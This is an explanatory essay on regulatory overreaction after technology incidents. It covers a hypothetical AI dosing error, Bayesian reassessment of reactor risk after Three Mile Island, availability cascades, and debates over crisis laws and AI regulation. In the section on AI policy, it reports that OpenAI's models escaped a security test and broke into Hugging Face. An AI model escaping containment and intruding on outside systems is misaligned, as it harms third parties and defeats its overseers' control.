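# Overreaction to AI incidents and the costs of regulatory backlash

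## What counts as overreacting to an accident

When a technology causes a visible accident, governments come under pressure to act, and the rules they write can do harm of their own. A rule may cost more than the danger warrants, miss the cause of the accident, or stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. Critics call this overreaction, or regulatory backlash. The complaint is an old one in nuclear power, and since 2023 it has become part of the argument over artificial intelligence, where people who fear heavy-handed rules and people who fear feeble ones often point to the same incidents. (An incident is an event in which a technology causes harm, or visibly could have caused it.)

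Suppose forty hospitals use an AI system to calculate drug doses for children. Over one weekend, the system recommends ten times the right dose of a sedative for eleven children, and nurses give it. All eleven recover, two of them after days in intensive care. By Monday the parents' phone videos are on the news, and the health minister has until about Thursday to decide what to do. Nobody yet knows whether the fault lies in the AI model, in the software that feeds it the children's weights, or in the way one ward used it. The minister can wait, switch the system off in one hospital or in all forty, or ban AI from hospitals altogether. Which of these would be an overreaction?

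### Size, aim and duration

Moshe Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines policy overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. Both the costs and the benefits can be objective or merely perceived, so whether a policy is an overreaction depends on interpretation as well as fact. That fits the way people use the word, but it gives a minister little guidance, because a ban that did nothing for safety but calmed the public might not count as an overreaction. Calm should count as a benefit if it changes what people do, as when parents who trust a hospital bring in a sick child sooner, but a policy's popularity alone should not.

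Under a more usable definition, a response is an overreaction if it is too large for the danger, has the wrong aim, or lasts too long. A response can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose that on Wednesday engineers trace the overdoses to a lost decimal point in the link between the AI system and one brand of electronic scales. The minister orders hospitals to put a warning label on every AI-assisted prescription for thirty days. Her order is small and brief, so it passes on size and duration, but it fails on aim because a label doesn't repair the link. This is mistargeting, which means aiming a response at something other than the cause of the incident, whatever the response's size. Suppose instead that she switches the system off wherever hospitals use those scales until the supplier repairs the link, which takes nine days. This order is right in size and aim, but it fails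 on duration if it is still in force four years later because no official wants to sign the document lifting it. If she had banned every kind of machine learning from hospitals for those nine days, including software that reads scans, the ban would have stopped the cause and ended on time, but it would have been far too large.

The three tests apply in the same way whatever the official's motive. In a blog article for the London School of Economics, *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines*, Maor distinguishes disproportionate responses that officials make by mistake from ones they choose. A minister may ban too much because the videos stand out far more than all the weeks when nothing went wrong, or because an election is near. The harm to patients is the same in both cases.

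### What the minister could have known

All three tests apply to what officials could have known when they made a rule or decided to keep it. On Monday the fault might be in the model itself, which would expose all forty hospitals, so switching the system off everywhere for a few days is a sensible precaution. On Wednesday the engineers report that only the scales are to blame, which means most of the hospitals were safe all along. Monday's order was still not an overreaction, but keeping it in force everywhere on Thursday would be.

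The same standard applies when later evidence seems to justify a reaction. If a minister bans all hospital AI on a hunch, and learns a year later that the scan readers had a dangerous fault, she was lucky, but her ban was still an overreaction on the day she made it. Officials are judged by what they *could* have known at the time, so one who never telephones the engineers can't plead ignorance of what they would have told her.

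Hindsight is useful for sorting outcomes into false alarms and missed alarms. A false alarm is a restriction on something that turns out not to be dangerous enough to justify it, while a missed alarm is a failure to restrict something that turns out to be dangerous enough.

| | The system turns out to be dangerous enough | The system turns out not to be |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restricts it** | Large harm prevented, at the cost of the restriction | False alarm: the cost of the restriction, for little or no harm prevented |
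| **Government leaves it alone** | Missed alarm: the harm that a restriction would have prevented | No restriction to pay for; small residual harm |

Restricting the dosing system also does harm that is easy to forget, because children still need sedatives while it is shut down, and tired doctors work out the doses by hand. Some of them will misplace a decimal point too. Substitution risk is the harm done by whatever people use in place of a restricted technology, and patients bear it in both cells of the table's upper row.

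A minister should restrict an AI system when her estimate of the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm the restriction would prevent if it is, exceeds the cost of the restriction. If that harm is fifty times the cost, she should restrict the system whenever she puts the probability of danger above 2 percent. In cases just above that threshold, about 49 in 50 restrictions will be false alarms even if she decides correctly every time. A long list of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of overreaction until someone has estimated the harm and the cost. If the harm is only twice the cost, she should restrict the system only when she thinks it is more likely than not to be dangerous, and the same list would be strong evidence of overreaction.

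### What an accident reveals

Everything now depends on p, and an accident changes p. The harm to the eleven children is already done. The minister has to worry about the next weekend, and the overdoses give her some evidence about it. An accident's signal value is what we can learn from it about the chance of worse accidents, apart from the harm it did itself, so even an accident that hurts nobody can have a high signal value.

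The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first thorough attempt to calculate how often American nuclear reactors would have serious accidents. It was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States. No commercial reactor of the kind it studied had yet melted its fuel, so there were no past meltdowns to count. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a staff of about sixty spent three years on the study. They listed thousands of possible chains of failures, used data on pumps, valves and human error to estimate how likely each link was to fail, and added up the probabilities of the chains that ended in a meltdown. They estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or one every two hundred years with a hundred reactors. The most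 likely meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant, and only about one in 5,000 would kill a thousand people or more.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered what the National Academies describe as a partial core melt. The accident did very little harm to anyone's health. How much more dangerous should a sensible person have thought reactors were the next morning?

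The accident was unlikely, but not extraordinarily so, if the true rate of melts was one per 20,000 reactor-years. By October 1975, American plants had run for some 200 reactor-years, and about 50 were operating. Carrying that forward to March 1979, with new plants opening each year, gives roughly 400 to 450 reactor-years, though Rasmussen told Congress 310 a month before the accident. At the assumed rate, the chance of seeing a melt within 450 reactor-years was a little over 2 percent.

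The usual way to turn such a surprise into a new estimate is Bayes' theorem, which combines an earlier belief (the prior) with new evidence. For an unknown accident rate, statisticians often describe the prior by a gamma distribution, which has a mean and a shape, written a. The shape measures how well founded the belief is. For the purpose of updating the mean, a prior of shape a is worth as much as having already watched a melts occur in 20,000a reactor-years. The ratio is always one in 20,000, but a large a means that a great deal of experience stands behind it. The accident adds one melt and 450 reactor-years, so the new estimate is

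(a + 1) / (20,000a + 450)

| Shape a | The old estimate is worth | New estimate, one melt in | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 melts in 200,000 reactor-years | 18,200 reactor-years | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1 melt in 20,000 | 10,200 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.1 melts in 2,000 | 2,200 | 9 times |
| 0.01 | 0.01 melts in 200 | 640 | 31 times |

Every row starts with the same estimate and adds the same accident. Someone who thought Rasmussen's 1975 figure was reliable should have at most doubled it, while someone who thought it was weakly supported should have expected a core melt somewhere among a hundred reactors every 22 years, instead of the 200 years the figure implied. Using 310 reactor-years instead of 450 changes the two middle rows only slightly, to 2 and 9.5.

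The NRC gave the uncertainty on its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way. If that range is read as having a 90% chance of containing the true value, the shape *a* is about 1.4, and the accident should have multiplied the estimate by about 1.7. But there were good reasons before the accident to think the range too narrow. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had called a severe accident exceedingly improbable while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1977 the NRC appointed an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's work. The committee praised the method, but according to a later NRC history it called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary, with its "soothing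 tones", did not reflect how uncertain the probabilities were. The NRC accepted the criticism. A regulator in April 1979 could therefore have justified a much smaller *a* from information already available, which makes a ninefold rise in the estimate a defensible reading of the evidence.

The choice of prior can also mislead specialists. Shortly before the accident, George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, made their own estimate, which Rasmussen cited to Congress in February 1979. They judged that Rasmussen's most likely value, 1.5 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, was probably ten times too low. But after they added the operating record, counting a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 as 0.03 of a melt, they arrived at 1.8, almost the same as Rasmussen's value. The statistician Robert Easterling explained why in *Comments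 on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980). Their prior was equivalent to having seen minus 0.88 melts in 120 reactor-years, which nearly cancelled the one imaginary melt that represented the critics' doubts. Conventional methods gave about 15 per 100,000. In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior favoured very small values more than their knowledge could justify. They also pointed out that the averages of the two estimates, 17 and 29 per 100,000, were much closer together than the most likely values.

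The minister's dosing system has been running for eight months, and nobody has spent three years mapping the chains of events that could make it fail. Whatever error rate the supplier quoted her, little evidence supports it, so one bad weekend should raise her estimate a lot. If the engineers find a cause they can fix, she should lower her estimate nearly as fast.

### Where the reactor calculation can go wrong

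The calculation counts Three Mile Island as one melt, but it may not have been the event that Rasmussen's team had forecast. In their account of a core melt, the molten fuel would eat through the concrete floor of the containment building and into the ground. At Three Mile Island it stayed inside the reactor vessel. If a partial melt doesn't count, the update adds 450 reactor-years and no melts, and the estimate falls by 2 percent for a shape of 1 and by 18 percent for a shape of 0.1. Five years after Three Mile Island, Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, used as evidence the fact that no core melt had yet occurred, and found that the average estimate dropped by a factor of two to four. (Lewis offered the calculation to illustrate the procedure and said that it was no argument for the decrease.) One could also count the accident as a fraction of a melt, as Apostolakis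 and Mosleh did with the cable fire. Counting it as half a melt, with a shape of 0.1, gives a fivefold rise.

Counting a partial melt that stays contained as zero melts seems the hardest option to defend, because it ignores evidence about how often cores melt. Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study estimated both how often cores melt and how often a melt then escapes the building. A contained partial melt should raise the first estimate and slightly lower the second.

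Near misses can also help estimate the risk of a severe accident, so that the estimate doesn't rest on a single event. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed some 19,400 reports of operating events at American nuclear plants between 1969 and 1979. They picked out 169 that could have contributed to severe core damage and estimated the chance that each would have led to it. The sum of these chances implied one case of severe damage in roughly 220 to 590 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's rate for core melts. About half of that total came from Three Mile Island itself, so the estimate is less independent of that accident than it looks. In the preface, the director of the centre that did the work wondered whether anyone could say if such an accident had been due every 4 years or every 100.

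The calculation also treats the accident rate as one fixed number, though the rate changes as engineers repair what breaks, and it differs between plants. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"*, argued that because corrections were made after each failure, the 1970s rate described past performance and was a poor guide to the future. Their review came from the same company that employed Minarick and Kukielka. In slides from after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Apostolakis reported estimates for 61 American reactors that averaged 4.7 in 100,000 per year, close to the 1975 figure, but estimates for individual plants differed by more than a factor of ten. He called the assumption that reactors are interchangeable "invalid".

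Repairs may improve safety less than engineers hope. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting reviewed all past core-melt accidents worldwide, estimated a rate of one in 3,704 reactor-years, and found little or no sign that operators had learned from earlier accidents. Their data came from lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher, and combined different designs and countries, so this is weak evidence about any particular American plant. Still, their estimated rate is more than five times the average in Apostolakis's slides, and the disagreement remains after forty more years of experience.

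That experience does affect how long a heightened response remains justified. Apostolakis counted 3,839 reactor-years for American plants of this type. With no second American core melt in that time, a person who began with a prior whose shape parameter was 0.1 should have lowered their risk estimate from one in 2,200 to about one in 5,300 per reactor-year. Some of the alarm that was reasonable in 1979 was no longer justified, and a rule that had barely justified its cost in 1979 deserved another look. But the lack of accidents could mean either that the danger had always been small or that the rules had worked. To tell which, somebody has to check which failures the rules caught.

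### When a rule is worth having

A rule is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its total burden: the cost of compliance, the benefits people lose because of it, and its substitution risk. The three tests follow from this condition. A rule of the wrong size imposes a burden greater than the harm it prevents. A mistargeted rule prevents almost no harm, so even a small burden is too much. And because estimates of the danger change over time, a rule must meet the condition every year it is in force.

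An accident's signal value changes the estimate of expected harm, which can decide whether a safety measure is justified. Suppose a modification halves the chance of a melt and costs $100,000 per reactor per year, and a melt destroys a billion dollars' worth of plant but does no other harm. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the modification saves an expected $25,000 per reactor per year, so a regulator should not require it. After the accident, a regulator who had thought the old estimate well founded (a shape of 1) would raise the expected saving to about $49,000 and still should not require the modification. One who had thought the estimate flimsy (a shape of 0.1) would raise the saving to about $225,000 and should require it. But if the reactors have to shut down while engineers fit the part, and utilities burn more coal in the meantime, the illness from that coal counts against the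 modification and could reverse the decision.

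## The view that accidents lead to harmful rules

People who fear backlash more than neglect doubt that any minister will make this calculation in the week after an accident. They expect fear to spread faster than evidence, legislators to act before anyone knows what went wrong, and the resulting law to remain in force after the fear has passed. Good experiments support some of these expectations, but others rest on a few well-told stories.

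### How alarm spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives the standard account. It begins with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is from how easily they can recall an example. An event's salience, or how easily it comes to mind, need not match its likelihood or harm. For example, hardly anyone is afraid of deer, although collisions with them killed about 100 Americans in 1996.

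The shortcut alone would produce many separate fears. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to explain why millions of people settle on the same one. In the hospital example, a father in another city sees the videos. He knows nothing about dosing software, but his neighbours look worried and he supposes that some of them know something, so he worries too, and the next family sees one more worried neighbour. This is an informational cascade. Nobody in it is being foolish, but a thousand worried people may have no more evidence between them than the first three had.

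A small difference in how easily one person is alarmed can determine how far alarm spreads. Suppose the videos alone alarm one parent in a hundred, a second parent becomes alarmed once one other person is, a third once two others are, and so on. All hundred end up alarmed. If the second parent instead needs to see two alarmed people, the alarm stops at one parent, even though the software is just as dangerous.

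Concern for reputation then discourages dissent. A hospital pharmacist who suspects the scales knows more than the crowd does, but she may look callous if she says so in the week of the videos, so she keeps quiet or declares herself deeply concerned. Either way, the alarm looks unanimous. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people had to match the length of a line. A third gave wrong answers when everyone else in the room, on Asch's instructions, gave the same wrong answer. Less than 1 percent did so when just one of the others disagreed with the group.

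Campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can speed up the process. Their main example is Lois Gibbs of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a buried chemical dump. The canal overflowed in 1976, and in 1978 Gibbs read frightening newspaper stories about it and began going door to door. Her group later took an adult's and a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. When the state's health commissioner proposed moving pregnant women and children under two, the other residents asked why their health mattered less. Within weeks the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 somebody leaked a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents before other scientists had reviewed it. The governor's expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had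 no visible effect on events. In May residents took two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness at Love Canal. That claim is less secure than it was in 1999, because in 2011 Austin and colleagues, using the state's records, found more premature births than expected among children born beside the canal before the evacuation. This finding may not justify $13.6 billion, but it makes Love Canal a poor example of an imaginary danger.

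A larger difficulty is that Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases because they fit, and they admit to exploiting the reader's own availability heuristic. Such cases show that a cascade can produce a costly law, but not how often accidents lead to one. Kuran and Sunstein also say the mechanism can work in reverse. When nobody seems worried about a real danger, anyone who raises it looks like a crank, and people keep their doubts to themselves. For that reason they say campaigners often do good, and Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, recommends vivid reminders to counter neglect. Since a cascade can accompany a false alarm or draw attention to a neglected danger, someone still has to assess the danger itself.

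### When probability drops out

Fear might still lead to sensible rules if frightened people cared how likely the danger was. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to get out of an imagined experiment. For some the experiment carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and for others a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

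| | 1% chance | 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Losing $20** | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| **Electric shock** | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

The danger is 99 times as likely in the second column as in the first, so someone who would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of one. These people offered about $7, which is 70 times as much. They also overpaid to avoid the small chance of losing money, but only by a factor of five or six.

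In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) applied the finding to law. He argued that if a bad outcome is frightening enough, people will demand government action almost regardless of the odds. The minister decides whether to restrict the dosing system by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. If the public ignores the probability, it will want the system switched off everywhere as badly on Thursday as it did on Monday, whatever the engineers have found in between.

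Sunstein's own experiment gives weaker support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold rise in the risk raised the average offer by 173 percent when he described the cancer plainly, and by 81 percent when he described it gruesomely. The difference was in the direction he predicted but was not statistically significant.

Later studies also found that people pay less attention to probability when a bad outcome isn't a loss of money, but the cause is less certain. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, had 40 students put a price on avoiding each of twelve drug side effects, such as memory loss or insomnia. The students then chose between risky drugs, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the price they had named. On average, their choices in the two versions differed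 46 percent of the time. But McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, doubt that emotion is needed to explain such results. A sum of money is already a number that people can multiply by a probability, but memory loss is not. *Money does not stink* describes an experiment with real bad smells and real losses of money, in which people again paid less attention to probability for the smells. This answers the complaint that earlier studies used imaginary outcomes, but it can't settle whether emotion is the cause, because a smell is both unpleasant and hard to multiply by a probability.

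Either explanation would give the minister trouble, because an overdosed child is frightening and is a specific case rather than a statistic. Sunstein concedes that people pay more attention to probability when they can plainly see the harm of ignoring it. Most people keep driving, for example, despite the risk of a crash. A ban on dosing software would test this quickly if it made patients wait longer for sedation, but much more slowly if it kept anyone from building a better system.

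### What the public may be getting right

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic judged laypeople's idea of risk "much richer than that of the experts", who he thought were leaving something out. He described surveys in which people ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths. Laypeople gave weight to whether a danger could kill many people at once, whether those exposed could control or refuse it, whether it fell on people who got none of the benefit, and whether it was new and poorly understood.

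In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein concluded that sensible law relies on statistics rather than ordinary people's judgement. A year later he accepted that the public has reason to care about painful deaths and unfairly shared risks, but attributed much of its disagreement with experts to neglect of probability.

Their explanations fit different evidence. Everything on Slovic's list is the same whether the chance of a shock is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the list can't explain why people offer $7 in the first case and $10 in the second. But a count of last year's deaths misses one risk of the dosing system. A tired doctor who misplaces a decimal point harms one child, while the same fault in software can harm children in forty hospitals over a weekend. Parents who dread the software more than the doctor may be responding to that risk and to the accident's signal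 value. The minister can't tell from their dread how much extra weight to give it.

### Who pays for the fear

In 1996 TWA Flight 800 crashed, killing all 230 people aboard, and many Americans suspected a bomb. A White House commission proposed new airport security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimated cost of more than $6 billion. They add that the measures might cause deaths, because some travellers would drive instead, and driving is far more dangerous than flying. Investigators later blamed exploding fuel vapour, so the measures did not address the cause of that crash. But after the hijackings of September 2001, few people would call airport security a wasted effort.

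Whether people notice a substitution risk like this one depends partly on availability, or how easily examples come to mind, as Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* The best-known attempt to count the deaths from driving instead of flying is by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he compared American road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated about 350 excess deaths, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Two years later he extended the count to twelve months and estimated about 1,500.

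The method assumes that 2001 would otherwise have looked like the years before it. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, trends and other factors, and estimated a larger total, up to 2,300 deaths. Su and colleagues (2009) disagreed about the cause. They found the rise in deaths concentrated in the Northeast, along with more alcohol and drugs in fatal crashes, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) responded with state-by-state data in which deaths rose more where driving had increased more.

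Even if Gigerenzer is right, most of these people died because travellers were afraid to fly, before any new rule could have discouraged them. Separate evidence about rules comes from Blalock and colleagues, who found in 2007 that the baggage screening introduced after the attacks cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent. Kuran and Sunstein predicted this kind of substitution risk, though a full account would also need to subtract any deaths the screening prevented.

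Critics of regulation often argue that money spent on the wrong danger could have saved lives elsewhere. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost $99 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for measures that controlled toxic substances, so moving money from toxic substance control to medicine looks like an easy way to save lives.

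The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that many of the costliest environmental measures in this research had never taken effect, so no money was being spent on them that could be moved elsewhere. The figures also leave out nonfatal illness and damage to nature, which are much of the reason for controlling pollution, and discounting gives less weight to cancers that lie decades ahead. The data are also limited as evidence for the argument about backlash because they don't show which measures followed an accident. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since measures from the Federal Aviation Administration, which has written many of its rules after crashes, had a median cost of $23,000, the lowest of any regulator in the study.

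### Why the rules stay

Kuran and Sunstein do not expect governments to repeal bad rules soon, because anyone who questions an established fear becomes less popular and has little chance of changing other minds alone. The legal scholar Roberta Romano found a second obstacle to repeal in how American legislatures work. Her example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, a month after the telecoms company WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she reviewed research on several of the act's requirements, such as the ban on auditors selling consulting services to the companies they audit. Most of the studies had found that such measures did little good, and Congress had barely discussed the requirements. Romano later argued that this is normal for laws passed in a crisis, because legislators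 have to act when they know least, and that their mistakes last because a minority can block repeal. She recommends sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

John Coffee, a legal scholar at Columbia, replied that without a crisis investors would get no reform. Congress also changed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, when it permanently exempted smaller companies from an outside audit of their financial controls, one of the act's most expensive requirements. That change took eight years, which gives Romano's argument some support. But the obstacles that make bad rules hard to repeal also protect good rules from lobbyists, and a sunset clause weakens those obstacles for both.

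### The case against crisis rules for AI

Sceptics of AI regulation have adopted most of this argument. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has come across in twenty years, and in 2023 he described fear of AI as a moral panic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which casts the company as an availability entrepreneur. The same year, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that states were considering more than a thousand AI bills and urged it to hold them back while people learned what the technology does.

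The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since most bills never become law. A company may profit from a rule that is also worth having, just as investors in AI may profit from not having it. Andreessen himself writes that a cascade does not show whether its topic is important, so proving that fear of AI spread this way would not settle whether the fear is justified.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) fears that Washington will respond to two incidents by restricting open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same week, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model and threatened sanctions. Moonshot's model is open-weight, but Stout considers open weights the wrong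 target because the alleged copying involved fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and the break-in came from a closed laboratory. He recommends improving security before banning open models.

He is right about the cause of the break-in. But the episode is weak evidence of backlash, because the officials he quotes threatened to punish theft and had not banned open-weight models. A rule could require his remedy, better security at the laboratories. He expects security to improve faster without legislation, but gives little reason to think that companies will do enough unprompted.

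In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing law, with modifications, can deal with AI's dangers. He thinks a comprehensive AI law would wrongly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defence. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, in support, but the post he quotes ends, "We can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws."

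Regulating by use would suit the dosing system well, since a health ministry knows what a safe dose is and can inspect hospitals. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had used them in medicine or commerce, so a regulator responsible for a particular use of AI would have had no reason to look at the test beforehand. Prosecutors could still apply the hacking laws afterwards.

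## The view that accidents get overdue rules passed

Other people look at the same history and worry that governments will do too little. They think officials usually know about a danger long before the accident, but the companies responsible have fought off every rule against it. In their view, the week of the hospital videos may be the minister's only chance in years to get a rule passed, and if she waits for everyone to calm down, she will get nothing. They also think governments miss real dangers more often than they act on false ones, and that AI accidents are especially likely to go by without a useful response.

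### Why reform waits for a disaster

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the American drug industry. He wanted lower prices and, later, a requirement that companies prove a drug worked before they sold it. By June 1962 other senators had weakened his bill so much that he denounced it on the Senate floor. A month later the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused since 1960 to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger bill, which President Kennedy signed in October.

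The law that let Kelsey refuse had a similar history. A bill to tighten drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a company sold an early antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing about a hundred people, many of them children. The following year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The 1962 law is an odd success, because most of it was Kefauver's answer to a different problem from thalidomide. Its main new requirement was proof that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing safety review had already kept it out of American pharmacies. The law did help with one gap that the affair exposed. The American distributor had given the tablets to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients, and the law tightened the FDA's control over such trials.

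The economist Sam Peltzman thought that answer did more harm than good. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, with little sign that the missing drugs were the useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines. His objection is serious because newspapers don't report the deaths of people who needed a drug that nobody developed.

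Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. That leaves roughly a twofold fall to attribute to American rules. And when the FDA had about 3,400 of the older drugs reviewed, it judged more than a thousand of them ineffective, so doctors had not been weeding out bad drugs as well as Peltzman supposed. Thalidomide is good evidence that a disaster can get a stalled bill passed, but how strict the bill should have been is still open to argument.

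Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, uses an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to explain how an industry can hold off a reform for years even if most people would gain from it. Suppose a rule on dosing software would be worth $5 to each of ten million patients and would cost one supplier $20 million. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but no patient will give up an afternoon for $5, while the supplier will readily spend $1 million fighting the rule. Olson called people in the patients' position a latent group. Coffee applies the term to investors. He argues that politicians find it worthwhile to organise investors only after a crash, and that the banks start winning again once the anger fades.

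Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in which regulation tightens after a crisis and then weakens. His main example of the weakening is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. By his account, regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them, and a court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors. Congress also raised the threshold for the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in bank assets. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high.

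Coffee's view is nearly the reverse of Romano's complaint that crisis laws are too hard to repeal. He grants that hurried laws contain mistakes, but says the counter-reaction usually removes them quickly. His oldest example doesn't fit that pattern. He describes the Bubble Act of 1720, which banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter, as an overreaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company, but by his own account the ban lasted until the railways needed capital a century later. The Act wasn't really a reaction to the crash either. Parliament passed it in June, the shares collapsed that autumn, and the company itself had backed the ban to get rid of competitors. There is also no reason to expect lobbyists to attack a law's mistakes first, because they will attack whatever costs their clients most, and in a good law that may be a part that works.

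The claim that reform comes *only* after a crisis is too strong even for finance. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked American financial laws by importance and found that the claim fitted securities laws well but banking laws much less well. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) traces seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that a close election or a big bank merger could also set off a major legislative effort. Still, even Romano (2024) finds that major financial laws are significantly more likely in crisis years. A weaker claim would be enough for Coffee's purpose, because a crisis that brings a good rule forward by ten years may prevent ten years of harm.

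Some disasters are much more likely than others to get overdue rules passed. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden and uncommon, cause harm or suggest that worse harm could follow, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes produced less pressure for prevention, partly because hardly anyone had organised to demand it, whereas earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers who kept asking for stronger buildings.

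### How many alarms are false

Even if disasters get rules passed, most of those rules might be bad. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators act against dangers that don't exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few works critical of health and environmental scares. For each case, they looked for a conclusion from international scientific bodies, then national agencies, then the research itself.

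To count as false, an alarm had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have done something about the suspected danger, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 percent or more, that the danger was not there. Their full list sorts as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
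| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Three Mile Island |
| Conflict between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Of the four false alarms, only the cancer warning on saccharin and American reluctance to allow irradiated food were restrictions. The other two were extra corn planting in 1971, against a blight that came back weaker than officials expected, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

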